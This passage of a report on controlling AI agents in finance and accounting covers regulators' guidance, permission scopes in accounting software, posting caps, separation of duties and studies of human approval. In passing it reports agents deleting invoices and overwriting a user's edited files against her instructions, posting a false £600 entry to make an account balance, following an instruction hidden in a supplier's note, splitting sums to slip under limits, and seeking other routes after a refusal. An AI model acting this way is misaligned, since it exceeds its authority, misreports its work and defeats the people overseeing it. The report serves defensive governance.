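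*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, explains why the old approach fits agents badly. Existing regimes assume that somebody has written down the logic behind a decision, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day, and that a validated version behaves the same way until the firm replaces it. But the reasons an agent gives may not be why it acted. It can carry false information from one session to the next without triggering any risk control, and it may produce different decisions from the same inputs. The vendor may also have changed the model since the bank tested it. These are good reasons to write separate guidance for agents, but they also make the absence of any guidance more worrying.

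The exclusion changes less than it may seem to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Banks won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are subject to the general expectations for banks. The agencies can also still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, which could well include letting an untested agent rewrite customers' balances.

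Opinion in the trade press is divided. In American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also published there, calls the footnote a challenge and "not a reprieve", since existing expectations still apply and no fixed framework could keep up. Both points can be true, because a bank that uses an agent still has duties but doesn't know what would satisfy them.

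In April the agencies planned to ask the industry "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it doesn't appear in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December. The OCC did propose new guidance on third-party risk in September, and it extended the comment period in November. That guidance matters for agents because most of them depend on a vendor.

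On 4 November the OCC also issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", and the OCC took the term from a recent executive order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework (OCC, 2026) has sections on permitted uses, human control, vendors, testing and audit, and includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

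A bank may classify an agent by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can send payments could therefore rank as riskier than an advanced one that only summarises reports. Controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow.

The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because examiners may ask about its section on human control and the bank should have an answer ready.

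### Singapore, the Financial Stability Board and the EU

The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further than the US bank agencies when it proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The guidelines would apply to all the financial institutions it regulates and expressly include generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would then test, oversee and monitor each use in proportion to that rating, and control any changes. Institutions would have 12 months to comply after the final version is issued. Breaching guidelines in Singapore doesn't itself lead to a fine, but a firm that neglects them can expect the authority to rate it as riskier.

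The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main financial centres, also consulted on AI in 2026. Its recommendations are not binding, and national authorities decide whether to turn them into rules for banks.

The EU's AI Act binds firms, but only for certain uses. In finance, its high-risk category includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, with an exception for detecting fraud. An agent that refuses someone a loan would probably fall into this category, but one that wipes the bank's ledger would not unless it also did one of the listed jobs.

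A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. Before using a system for credit or insurance decisions, the firm must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and insurance decisions.

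| Text | Who it covers | Does it bind? | Before deployment | While the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's 2026 and 2027 reports | US brokers | No, though FINRA's rules do | Test the model, narrow its access, decide where people approve | Log its actions, be able to shut it down |
| FCA's November page | UK financial firms, and technology companies that may need a licence | It rests on rules that do | Understand the agent's autonomy and risks | Control it in real time and under stress |
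| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion | No | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents |
| OCC's framework | OCC examiners | No | Examiners may look at permitted uses, risk tier and testing | Examiners may look at human control and monitoring |
| Singapore's 2025 proposal | All institutions its financial authority regulates | No, but it affects how the authority rates them | List, rate and test each use | Oversee, monitor and control changes |
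| EU AI Act | Firms using high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Assess effects on rights, assign trained overseers | Monitor, keep logs, report serious incidents |

### Should the rules name the technology?

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* favours the same approach over new AI-specific regimes. A neutral rule treats an error in a broker's client ledger the same way whether a clerk, a script or an agent caused it. If FINRA instead wrote a rule for "AI agents", a vendor could relabel its product as workflow software and argue that the rule didn't apply.

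Names for technology also go out of date. Within a year, the SEC and the OCC both switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Guidance that depends on the type of technology can also leave gaps. SR 26-2, for example, covers the credit score but not the agent that acts on it.

Most of the British industry seems content with neutral rules. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that respondents to the review asked for clarity rather than changes. *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response from UK Finance, a trade body with about 300 member firms, lists liability, definitions and human oversight as areas where it is unclear how existing principles apply to agents.

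Rule 3110 requires a "reasonably designed" system, which could mean very different amounts of testing. Suppose a broker's agent will post 10,000 entries a month. If it gets all 300 test entries right, and the tests resemble the real work, the broker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, or 100 wrong entries a month. With 3,000 correct test entries, the limit falls to about 0.1%, or ten a month, but someone has to check ten times as many entries.

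Requiring a fixed number of tests would cause its own problems. A broker could comply by passing 3,000 tests in January and be running a different model by March. Some firms would also stop at the required number even where the agent's job called for more. The industry is split over how much detail it wants from regulators. According to TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some of the lobby group's members would welcome non-binding worked examples, while others want further clarification only for problems that the evidence has clearly established.

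Regulators can write more specific rules without naming a technology if they base them on what the system does. The EU already does this for trading. Ren and colleagues describe its RTS 6 rule, which requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The rule applies to both fixed programs and language models. FINRA's suggestion about payment and trading systems similarly depends on what the agent can reach. A comparable rule for any software that changes client records could require limits outside the model and a tested way to restore the data. It wouldn't specify how many tests are enough, but a two-partner advice firm would at least know which controls were required.

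## What access should an agent be given?

A firm can instruct an agent not to pay bills, or it can give the agent a credential that doesn't work for payments. The model can misread or lose the instruction, but the payment system enforces the credential's permissions whatever the model produces. Firms should therefore use permissions to block anything the agent must never do, and instructions for matters of judgement, such as which expense account suits a train ticket.

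Ellen Choi, who runs the accounting consultancy Edgefield Group, described a near miss in Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*. She had given an AI assistant read-only access to monitor revenue from her company's online courses. The assistant mistook one firm's unusual but legitimate purchases for duplicate payments, prepared a refund of thousands of dollars and recommended that she send it. It couldn't send the refund itself, so Choi only had to say no. She then had the assistant turn the mistake into a general rule to compare several sources before recommending anything consequential. The rule may improve its next recommendation, but the lack of write access prevented the mistaken refund. Choi still doesn't let the assistant act alone.

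Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation told Accounting Today that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, kept replacing her edited files with its own earlier versions. She had only instructions to rely on. She saved an instruction to ask first as a permanent setting, but it didn't hold in new sessions. She now asks for suggestions in the chat, or saves her version under another name or in another location. Using another location is safest if the agent can't write to it.

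### A separate identity for each agent

An agent often starts out with the login of whoever set it up, because that takes no extra work. It then has all of that person's access, and the log records its actions under their name. If the firm has to cut the agent off quickly, it locks that person out too. An agent with its own account can have narrower rights than any employee, and the firm can close the account without interrupting anyone's work.

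*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a company where agents took over identity checks on applicants for a US consumer credit product. The company's system for managing logins was built for employees with job descriptions. It had no procedure for limiting a machine's account to one agent's task, so the agents ran on general service accounts (logins for software) with far more access than they needed. In later access reviews, reviewers found permissions that no role justified and treated them as a control failure, even though no agent had misused them.

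Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated firm must be able to show an auditor that an agent could not have exceeded its task, and a clean log shows only that it did not. Their account covers a single deployment whose records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the details. But many firms organise their access reviews around job titles and will probably run into the same problem.

Separate accounts for agents stop being useful if several agents share one. One agent may use another to fetch documents, then refuse an applicant based on them. If both use the same account, the log may not show which agent made a mistake.

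### Only the access the task needs

Under least privilege, the firm limits which records an agent may read as well as which it may change. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a large US accounting firm, told Accounting Today that in a test, an agent for summarising internal information had more access than it needed and began to pull in material unrelated to its task. The firm narrowed the agent's access, wrote more specific instructions and added human review where the output could have an effect.

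Schellman's agent did no harm, but the same fault could be serious at a law firm. An agent drafting a letter for one client might include a settlement figure from another's file. Read-only access wouldn't prevent this, so the firm would have to limit the agent to one client's folder at a time.

Permissions also tend to grow, as people widen an agent's access to fix a problem and don't narrow it afterwards. Reviews help only if someone acts on them. At Two Sigma, employees had warned for years about open write access to live trading models. Han argues that a firm should reauthorise an agent whenever its model or its arrangement with other agents materially changes. This makes more sense than waiting for an annual review, since a new model may use the same permissions differently.

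A firm can also issue a credential that expires, such as a token for closing one client's March books that stops working when the job should be finished. The agent at PocketOS that found a token in an unrelated file probably couldn't have used one that expired this way. Expiry does little to restrain an agent during the job, though, because a deletion takes seconds. An agent can also renew some short-lived tokens. According to Sage's developer page *Authentication*, an access token for its accounting software lasts five minutes, but it comes with a refresh token that lasts 31 days and can be exchanged for a new access token and refresh token. An agent that keeps renewing them keeps its access indefinitely. If the firm revokes the refresh token, the agent can still work for up to five minutes, because nobody can revoke the access token.

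Before an agent gets access to live books, the firm should try it on a separate test system with a separate credential. If the test credential also opens the live books, only the agent's instructions keep it out of them. Xero, an accounting platform popular with small firms, provides a Demo Company with sample data that users can reset, and recommends starting there. Sample data is tidier than most clients' records, however, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a client who pays many suppliers in cash.

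### Drafts, approvals and reversals

Staging means the agent prepares an entry as a draft, which doesn't change any balance until someone posts it. The control works only if the agent can't post the draft itself. If its credential permits posting and it waits for a "yes" in the chat, the approval requirement is just another instruction the agent could lose, as Yue's email agent apparently did. The bookkeeper should post the draft with her own login, which the agent can't use. Even then, the control depends heavily on how carefully she reads the draft.

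An agent should rarely have permission to delete financial records. To correct a wrong entry, it can propose a reversing entry for the same amount in the opposite direction. This corrects the total and lets an auditor see both the mistake and the correction. Sage's test agent, which deleted an invoice because it looked like a duplicate, could have flagged it and left both invoices in place.

An agent that can't delete records can still destroy information by editing them. Changing an invoice from £9,000 to zero has much the same effect as deleting it. Voiding an invoice or merging two clients' records can also have that effect. The firm therefore needs to block every kind of request that removes or overwrites the old information. Where the law requires the firm to erase someone's personal data, an employee can do it.

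### A month-end agent at a small firm

An accounting firm with eight staff might want an agent to help close its clients' books each month. For each action the agent would take, the firm can ask whether it could undo a mistake on its own, and whether anyone outside the firm would act on the mistake before it was fixed.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bank feed | Allowed, one client at a time | Changes nothing, though the data is confidential |
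| Draft an entry | Allowed | The bookkeeper can discard it, and no balance changes |
| Post an entry | Allowed with approval | The firm can reverse it, but reports and tax figures may pick it up first |
| Pay a bill | Barred | The money leaves the firm's control and may not come back |
| Change client details | Barred | Easy to change back, but a payment or letter may already have gone to the wrong place |
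| Submit a return | Barred | The tax office receives it at once, and the client may owe a penalty even if the firm amends it |

The agent can still help with the barred actions by preparing the return and listing the bills that are due. An employee can then submit the return and pay the bills. A firm might reasonably be less strict about a client's postal address than about the client's bank details. But the accounting software may use one permission for both, in which case the firm has to apply the stricter rule to the whole client record.

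### How much an agent can post before anyone looks

After a few good months, the firm might let the agent post routine entries of up to £500 without approval. If it posts 40 an hour and nobody looks for six hours, it can make 240 entries worth £120,000:

£500 × 40 × 6 = £120,000

This is the most the agent could post. The firm's likely loss is lower, since some entries would be right and the firm could reverse the others. Checking every hour would reduce the exposure to £20,000. A cumulative cap would reduce it to £5,000 by stopping the agent once its entries since the last check reached that total. Posting at the same rate, the agent would reach the cap after ten entries, or 15 minutes.

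The £500 limit on each entry doesn't limit the total an agent can post. An agent that gets an error when it tries to post £1,200 may split the sum into three entries of £400, which are each within the limit but all count towards the cumulative cap. The cap has to add up every entry without offsetting one against another, because a wrong payment and a wrong receipt can almost cancel out. It also has to cover all the firm's agents together, because five agents with separate £5,000 caps could post £25,000. A program outside the model must keep the count and block any entry that would exceed the cap. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because it couldn't block orders.

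Some actions, such as changing an address or sending an email, involve no money, so the firm also needs to limit how many the agent can take. That limit should count the records affected rather than the requests, since one request can change thousands of records.

The cap causes trouble when the firm sets it far below the normal volume of work. If the 240 entries are an ordinary day's work, someone has to check and release the agent about every 15 minutes. The firm can have a fixed program compare each entry with an invoice and a bank payment, then set a higher cap for entries that match both and keep the £5,000 cap for the rest. The agent shouldn't decide which entries match, because it could then put its own mistakes under the higher cap.

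### The agent that posts should not reconcile

In April 2026 the FCA censured Sapia Partners for failing to separate duties over client money. Sapia held money for clients of Vertus, a wealth manager (later renamed WealthTek) that operated under Sapia's licence for part of that time.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), people at Vertus entered payments, validated them and did the reconciliations, although Sapia had claimed in its written policies from 2017 that it segregated duties, including reconciliations. Each payment required one person to enter it and another to validate it. But records from March 2016 to March 2020 show only two people doing the reconciliations, and both were also involved in approving payments from the same accounts. One prepared each reconciliation and the other, generally the more junior, signed it off. An audit had raised concerns about the separation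 of roles as early as 2015. Clients deposited about £150 million in the accounts over the six years of failings.

Sapia broke the rules by exposing clients to the risk of theft from the accounts, so the FCA didn't have to show that anyone had stolen from them. Sapia agreed to pay £19.6 million to WealthTek's clients. Without that agreement and its cooperation, it would have faced a £7.4 million fine, according to the FCA's *Sapia agrees to pay more than £19m to WealthTek clients*. The FCA has separately charged WealthTek's principal partner with offences including fraud and money laundering, and the trial is due in September 2027.

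A reconciliation is meant to reveal payments that shouldn't have happened, and someone who approved such a payment has a reason to explain it away. An agent has no money to hide, but letting it both post entries and reconcile them fails too. The agent that posted £600 to miscellaneous expense was also responsible for making the account balance, and the false entry let it finish both tasks. A reconciling agent with a read-only credential can't post a false entry, so it can only report the £600 difference to a person.

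Two agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent posts 1,000 entries, of which 20 are wrong. A second agent that catches 90% of errors would leave two. But if ten of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second agent misses all ten and catches nine of the other ten, which leaves 11. A fixed program that compares the ledger with the bank statement doesn't share the misunderstanding, so the firm should use one for the comparison and have a person judge the explanations for any differences.

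Small firms often can't separate duties fully. Under the guidance reprinted in the FCA's notice, a firm with too few staff should compensate with other controls, such as frequent review by senior managers. Agents may make this easier, because a two-partner firm without the money for a second bookkeeper can still afford a read-only agent that checks the bank accounts every morning.

### What QuickBooks, Xero and Sage allow

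The permission table is only as good as the accounting software's ability to enforce it. Developers call the permissions attached to a token its scopes. The three platforms' developer pages describe quite different ones:

| Platform | Read-only access? | Limits by type of record? | One client's books only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickBooks Online | Not listed | Separates accounting from payments, nothing finer | Yes |
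| Xero | Yes | Yes, with the new scopes | Yes, with a custom connection |
| Sage Accounting | Yes | No | Only if the user has access to one business |

QuickBooks is the hardest to restrict. Intuit's *Learn about scopes* lists one scope for all accounting data and another for processing payments. An app with the accounting scope can both read and update data, so an agent that only needs to read invoices also gets permission to change them. In *Oauth endpoint level permissions* (2024), a thread on the QuickBooks forum, a developer asked how to limit the accounting scope to some functions, and the person who replied only offered to pass the question on. However, Intuit's *Set up OAuth 2.0* explains that each token works for only one company's books.

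Sage offers two levels of access, "readonly" and "full_access". Read-only access is enough for an agent that reconciles accounts, but one that drafts entries needs full access. According to *Authentication*, a token belongs to a user and gives access to every business that user can open. If a partner with 60 clients authorises the agent, it can reach all 60 sets of books. If a request doesn't name a business, Sage uses the user's main one, which may be the wrong one. The firm can avoid both problems by creating a separate user for the agent with access to only one client's books.

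Xero's permissions have recently become much more specific. Apps created since 2 March 2026 must use separate scopes for records such as invoices, payments, bank transactions and manual journals. Most of these scopes have read-only versions. Older apps have until September 2027 to switch. Xero's *Granular Scopes* says that a request outside the granted scopes returns an error. It also warns that if a firm renews an old app's authorisation, new scopes are added to the existing ones, so the app keeps its broad permission. To remove that permission, the firm has to disconnect and reconnect the app.

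Even under the new scopes, an agent with permission to draft manual journals can also post them. Workato's *Xero*, a guide to an automation tool, shows that whoever creates a manual journal chooses whether its status is draft or posted.

The choice of connector matters as much as the scopes. Xero's connector for Claude is read-only, and Xero says Claude can't use it to "create, edit, approve, reconcile or pay". But Xero also publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. That server includes tools for creating payments and manual journals, changing contacts and deleting payroll timesheets. Its default scopes are broad, though a firm can list narrower ones during set-up. Xero's example of a narrower list still includes the scope for contacts, and the month-end agent shouldn't be able to change contacts.

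Atlar, a platform for managing company cash, has a better design. Its firm-wide setting for agents is off by default. If a manager sets it to read-only, Atlar says, an agent can't change anything, even when the employee who connected it can. An employee therefore can't give an agent write access by mistake.

If the platform's scopes are too coarse, a small firm can keep the agent out of the ledger. The firm exports the bank feed and recent entries to a file, and the agent writes proposed entries to another file. The bookkeeper then checks and imports them. This works even with QuickBooks, although the agent sees the books only as they were at the last export. A firm that uses Xero can also buy an approval product. ApprovalMax's *Posting Preferences for Xero Manual Journals* describes one that sends approved journals to Xero as drafts by default, though a firm can choose to post them immediately.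 The agent must not also have its own connection to Xero, because it could use that to bypass the approval.

A larger firm can build a gate, a program between the agent and the accounting software. The gate holds the real credential, and the agent never receives it. When the agent asks to create a draft, the gate checks which agent is asking, whether that agent may do this for this client, and how much of its cap is left. If all three checks pass, the gate forwards the request. Guda and colleagues describe a similar design that has no cap but also checks that the agent is relying on the company's current policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the log from such a gate is enough to tell whether a case followed all their rules.

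The most fragile assumption is that every request goes through the gate. Guda and colleagues call a route around it "the dominant practical failure mode". An old script with its own token would be one such route, and a browser still signed in to QuickBooks on the agent's computer might be another. The gate also enforces whatever the firm has written down, including mistakes, so it will let through the wrong requests if someone gives the agent the wrong role.

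A gate also doesn't stop an agent from using its permissions badly. An agent with permission to post entries under £500 can post 240 false ones without breaking a rule. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, similarly asks whether firms control "intended outcomes" as well as "permitted actions". Limits on the total value and number of entries help because they apply even when each entry looks permissible.

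### What tight limits cost

Limits on an agent reduce the time it saves. If a bookkeeper needs two minutes to write an entry, 240 entries a day take her eight hours. Approving the agent's drafts at 30 seconds each takes two hours, so the firm saves six hours instead of eight. At £25 an hour, approval costs £50 a day, or £1,000 over 20 working days. That is worth paying if it prevents a £20,000 accident more often than once every 20 months. A cumulative cap takes less of her time if the agent seldom reaches it, but it doesn't stop errors below the cap.

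A restricted agent may also be unable to do the job. When Xero's connector for Claude was new, it provided financial summaries but no invoices or transactions, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Xero's Claude integration gives only read-only summaries* (2026). An accountant could use it to ask about cash flow but not to trace a missing payment. Anthropic's *Xero* page now also lists tools for reading invoices and bills, which make the connector more useful while its access remains read-only.

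In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, the model saw only selected fields from each applicant's documents, with personal details removed. Cases that needed anything else went to a person. About four in five applications finished the same day, compared with an earlier median of two to three days. The rest went to human review, which took up to a week. At the earlier volume of around 100 cases a day, staff would review about 20, only some of them because of the restricted data.

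Guda and colleagues also argue that limiting an agent's access can make a system faster. Outside services such as credit bureaus accept only so many requests an hour, so the system can handle more cases if each one needs fewer requests. If a bureau allows 600 requests an hour, an agent that makes two per case can handle 300 cases an hour, while one that makes six can handle 100. They credit least privilege with reducing the number of requests per case. But a list of permitted tools doesn't stop an agent from using one of them six times, so the firm would also need to limit the number of requests.

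A firm can adjust an agent's access over time. It can start by letting the agent only draft entries, count how many the bookkeeper corrects, and then let the agent post the one kind it almost always gets right, such as monthly bank charges. If errors increase, the firm can withdraw that permission and leave the rest of the agent's work unchanged.

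## When does human approval catch a wrong action?

If an agent can only draft entries and a bookkeeper has to post them with her own login, the firm knows that a person approved every entry, but not whether she would have noticed a wrong one. To catch a wrong entry, she needs evidence the agent didn't write, time to read it, enough skill to judge it, and the freedom to reject the entry without getting into trouble.

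### How often people click "approve"

The best published figures come from programming. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests from an agent that is right 99.5% of the time.

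Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad approval request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had no data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they don't by themselves explain the decline. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

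Many users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The rise could reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

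Comparable figures for accounts staff are hard to find. Psychologists call the general problem automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A bookkeeper will probably correct fewer errors too if her accounting package lets her approve an entry with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it.

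Evidence also suggests that experienced staff do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real work. Many of the studies that did find the bias used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the subject and an incentive to hurry. A bookkeeper who knows her clients should therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but her firm would need to measure how much better.

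### Evidence the agent didn't write

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It asks a human reviewer for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

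This example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, who gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each to approve or refuse. Half of the requests broke a rule that the user had set. Each volunteer worked with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
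| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more facts. The further gain from linking those facts could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious, whereas a bookkeeper might see one wrong draft in 200.

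Most products resemble the top of this table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the typical request shows a raw command on a single line, and that users who see only "Allow this action?" are "essentially guessing". A useful screen for approving a supplier's bill would show the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's previous bills beside the draft. An ordinary program should fetch these documents from the firm's records, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

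*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who wrongly trusted an agent's log of a takeaway order. The agent had logged adding three items to the basket, but the basket held two. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it with 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A firm that asks its reviewers whether they like a new approval screen may therefore get a misleading answer.

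### Time, skill and the freedom to refuse

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement, much like a ledger entry that balances but has the wrong explanation. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

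Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so five more minutes wouldn't have been enough to catch every one they missed. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in accounting, someone who understands leases should approve lease entries, even if a colleague knows the software better.

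A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but a firm shouldn't rely on an earlier failure to keep its reviewers alert.

A bookkeeper with a target of 200 drafts an hour has 18 seconds for each. If refusing one means ten minutes of explanation, a refusal takes as long as 33 approvals, so she will refuse only when she is nearly certain the draft is wrong. To make refusing easier, the firm can count a refusal as finished work and let her pass a doubtful entry to a colleague with one click. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a denial, so the firm also has to enforce her refusal. If she rejects a payment to a new bank account, the payment system should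 block every payment to that account until she lifts the block.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs evidence that it works. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show staff a fake weapon to test whether they notice it. An accounting firm could similarly slip 20 wrong drafts a month into its bookkeeper's review queue, with a program to stop them from posting even if she approves them. If she catches 12, her measured rate is 60%, but with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Several months of results would narrow that range.

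### Mills and Breeden on human review

Mills writes that firms will have to specify what the person overseeing an agent is expected to do, what information she gets, when she can intervene, how the firm records her objections and where she can escalate them, because keeping a person "in the loop" won't satisfy a regulator on its own. He expects more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action is valuable or matters to a customer's outcome.

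Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change*, given at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, that relying on a human in the loop "for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. She was talking about agents that shop and pay as well as agents that trade. Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that she called such review unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading when she took questions afterwards, and that the alternatives under consideration include kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

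Approving each order is impractical in fast trading because the price may move while a person spends 15 seconds reviewing it. She has to apply her judgement beforehand, by setting limits. In bookkeeping, a bill due in 30 days can wait a few hours for review, but there are too many entries for a person to review each one.

### Two ways to spend 8.3 hours

If a firm's agents carry out 2,000 actions a day and 0.5% are wrong, that makes ten errors a day. Spending 15 seconds on each check would take 8.3 hours to cover every action. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, four of the ten get through.

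Suppose that 100 of the actions are irreversible, such as payments and tax filings. Checking only those for five minutes each also takes 8.3 hours. The table assumes that this careful review catches 95% of errors and that irreversible actions go wrong at the same rate as the others, which means one irreversible action goes wrong every two days.

| | Check all 2,000 quickly | Check the 100 irreversible ones carefully |
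|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Irreversible errors that get through | 0.2 a day (one in 5 days) | 0.025 a day (one in 40 days) |
| Reversible errors that get through | 3.8 a day | 9.5 a day |

Careful review lets through more than twice as many errors in total, but only an eighth as many irreversible ones. Each day it stops 0.175 more irreversible errors and lets through 5.7 more reversible ones, so it is the better choice if an irreversible error costs more than about 33 times as much as a reversible one. If a wrong entry costs £50 to find and correct, the break-even cost of an irreversible error is about £1,630, and a payment to the wrong account can easily exceed that.

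The firm then has to find about 190 reversible errors a month through reconciliation. Some will be easy to find, such as a bill the agent entered twice, because the ledger won't match the supplier's statement. Reconciliation will miss entries that balance, such as a repair recorded as new equipment or the £600 that the adviser's agent posted to miscellaneous expense. Reversible errors can also become expensive if nobody finds them in time. A wrong VAT code, for example, takes a minute to correct before the firm files the return but longer afterwards.

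Both catch rates may be too high. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests when they had a bare description and about 16 seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took minutes and still missed most of the hidden defects. But even if careful review catches only 80% of errors instead of 95%, an irreversible error gets through once in ten days, half as often as with quick checks that catch 60%.

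The choice of agent also affects how much time review takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Approving a plan before the work starts

Firms can also involve people at other points in the job. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards.

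Byron Patrick of the accounting-software company Karbon told Accounting Today that he asked an AI assistant to pull together his thoughts after a customer conversation, and it also created a shared document and drafted a message to his team. He now requires it to give him a plan before acting. People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, but a person who asks for changes has at least considered the plan.

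A plan can't include what the agent has yet to find out. A reviewer might reasonably approve "Remove the duplicate invoices" before anyone has opened the invoices to check whether they are duplicates. The agent may also depart from the plan, as it did when it copied the raw invoice rows for the auditor. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

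The plan protects the firm better if a program can enforce it. A bookkeeper might approve up to 40 entries in one client's March books, worth no more than £18,000 in total, with no deletions. The program would then block a 41st entry. The approved plan becomes a temporary permission limit, unlike Patrick's rule, which is an instruction the agent could lose.

### Approval through a channel the agent can't use

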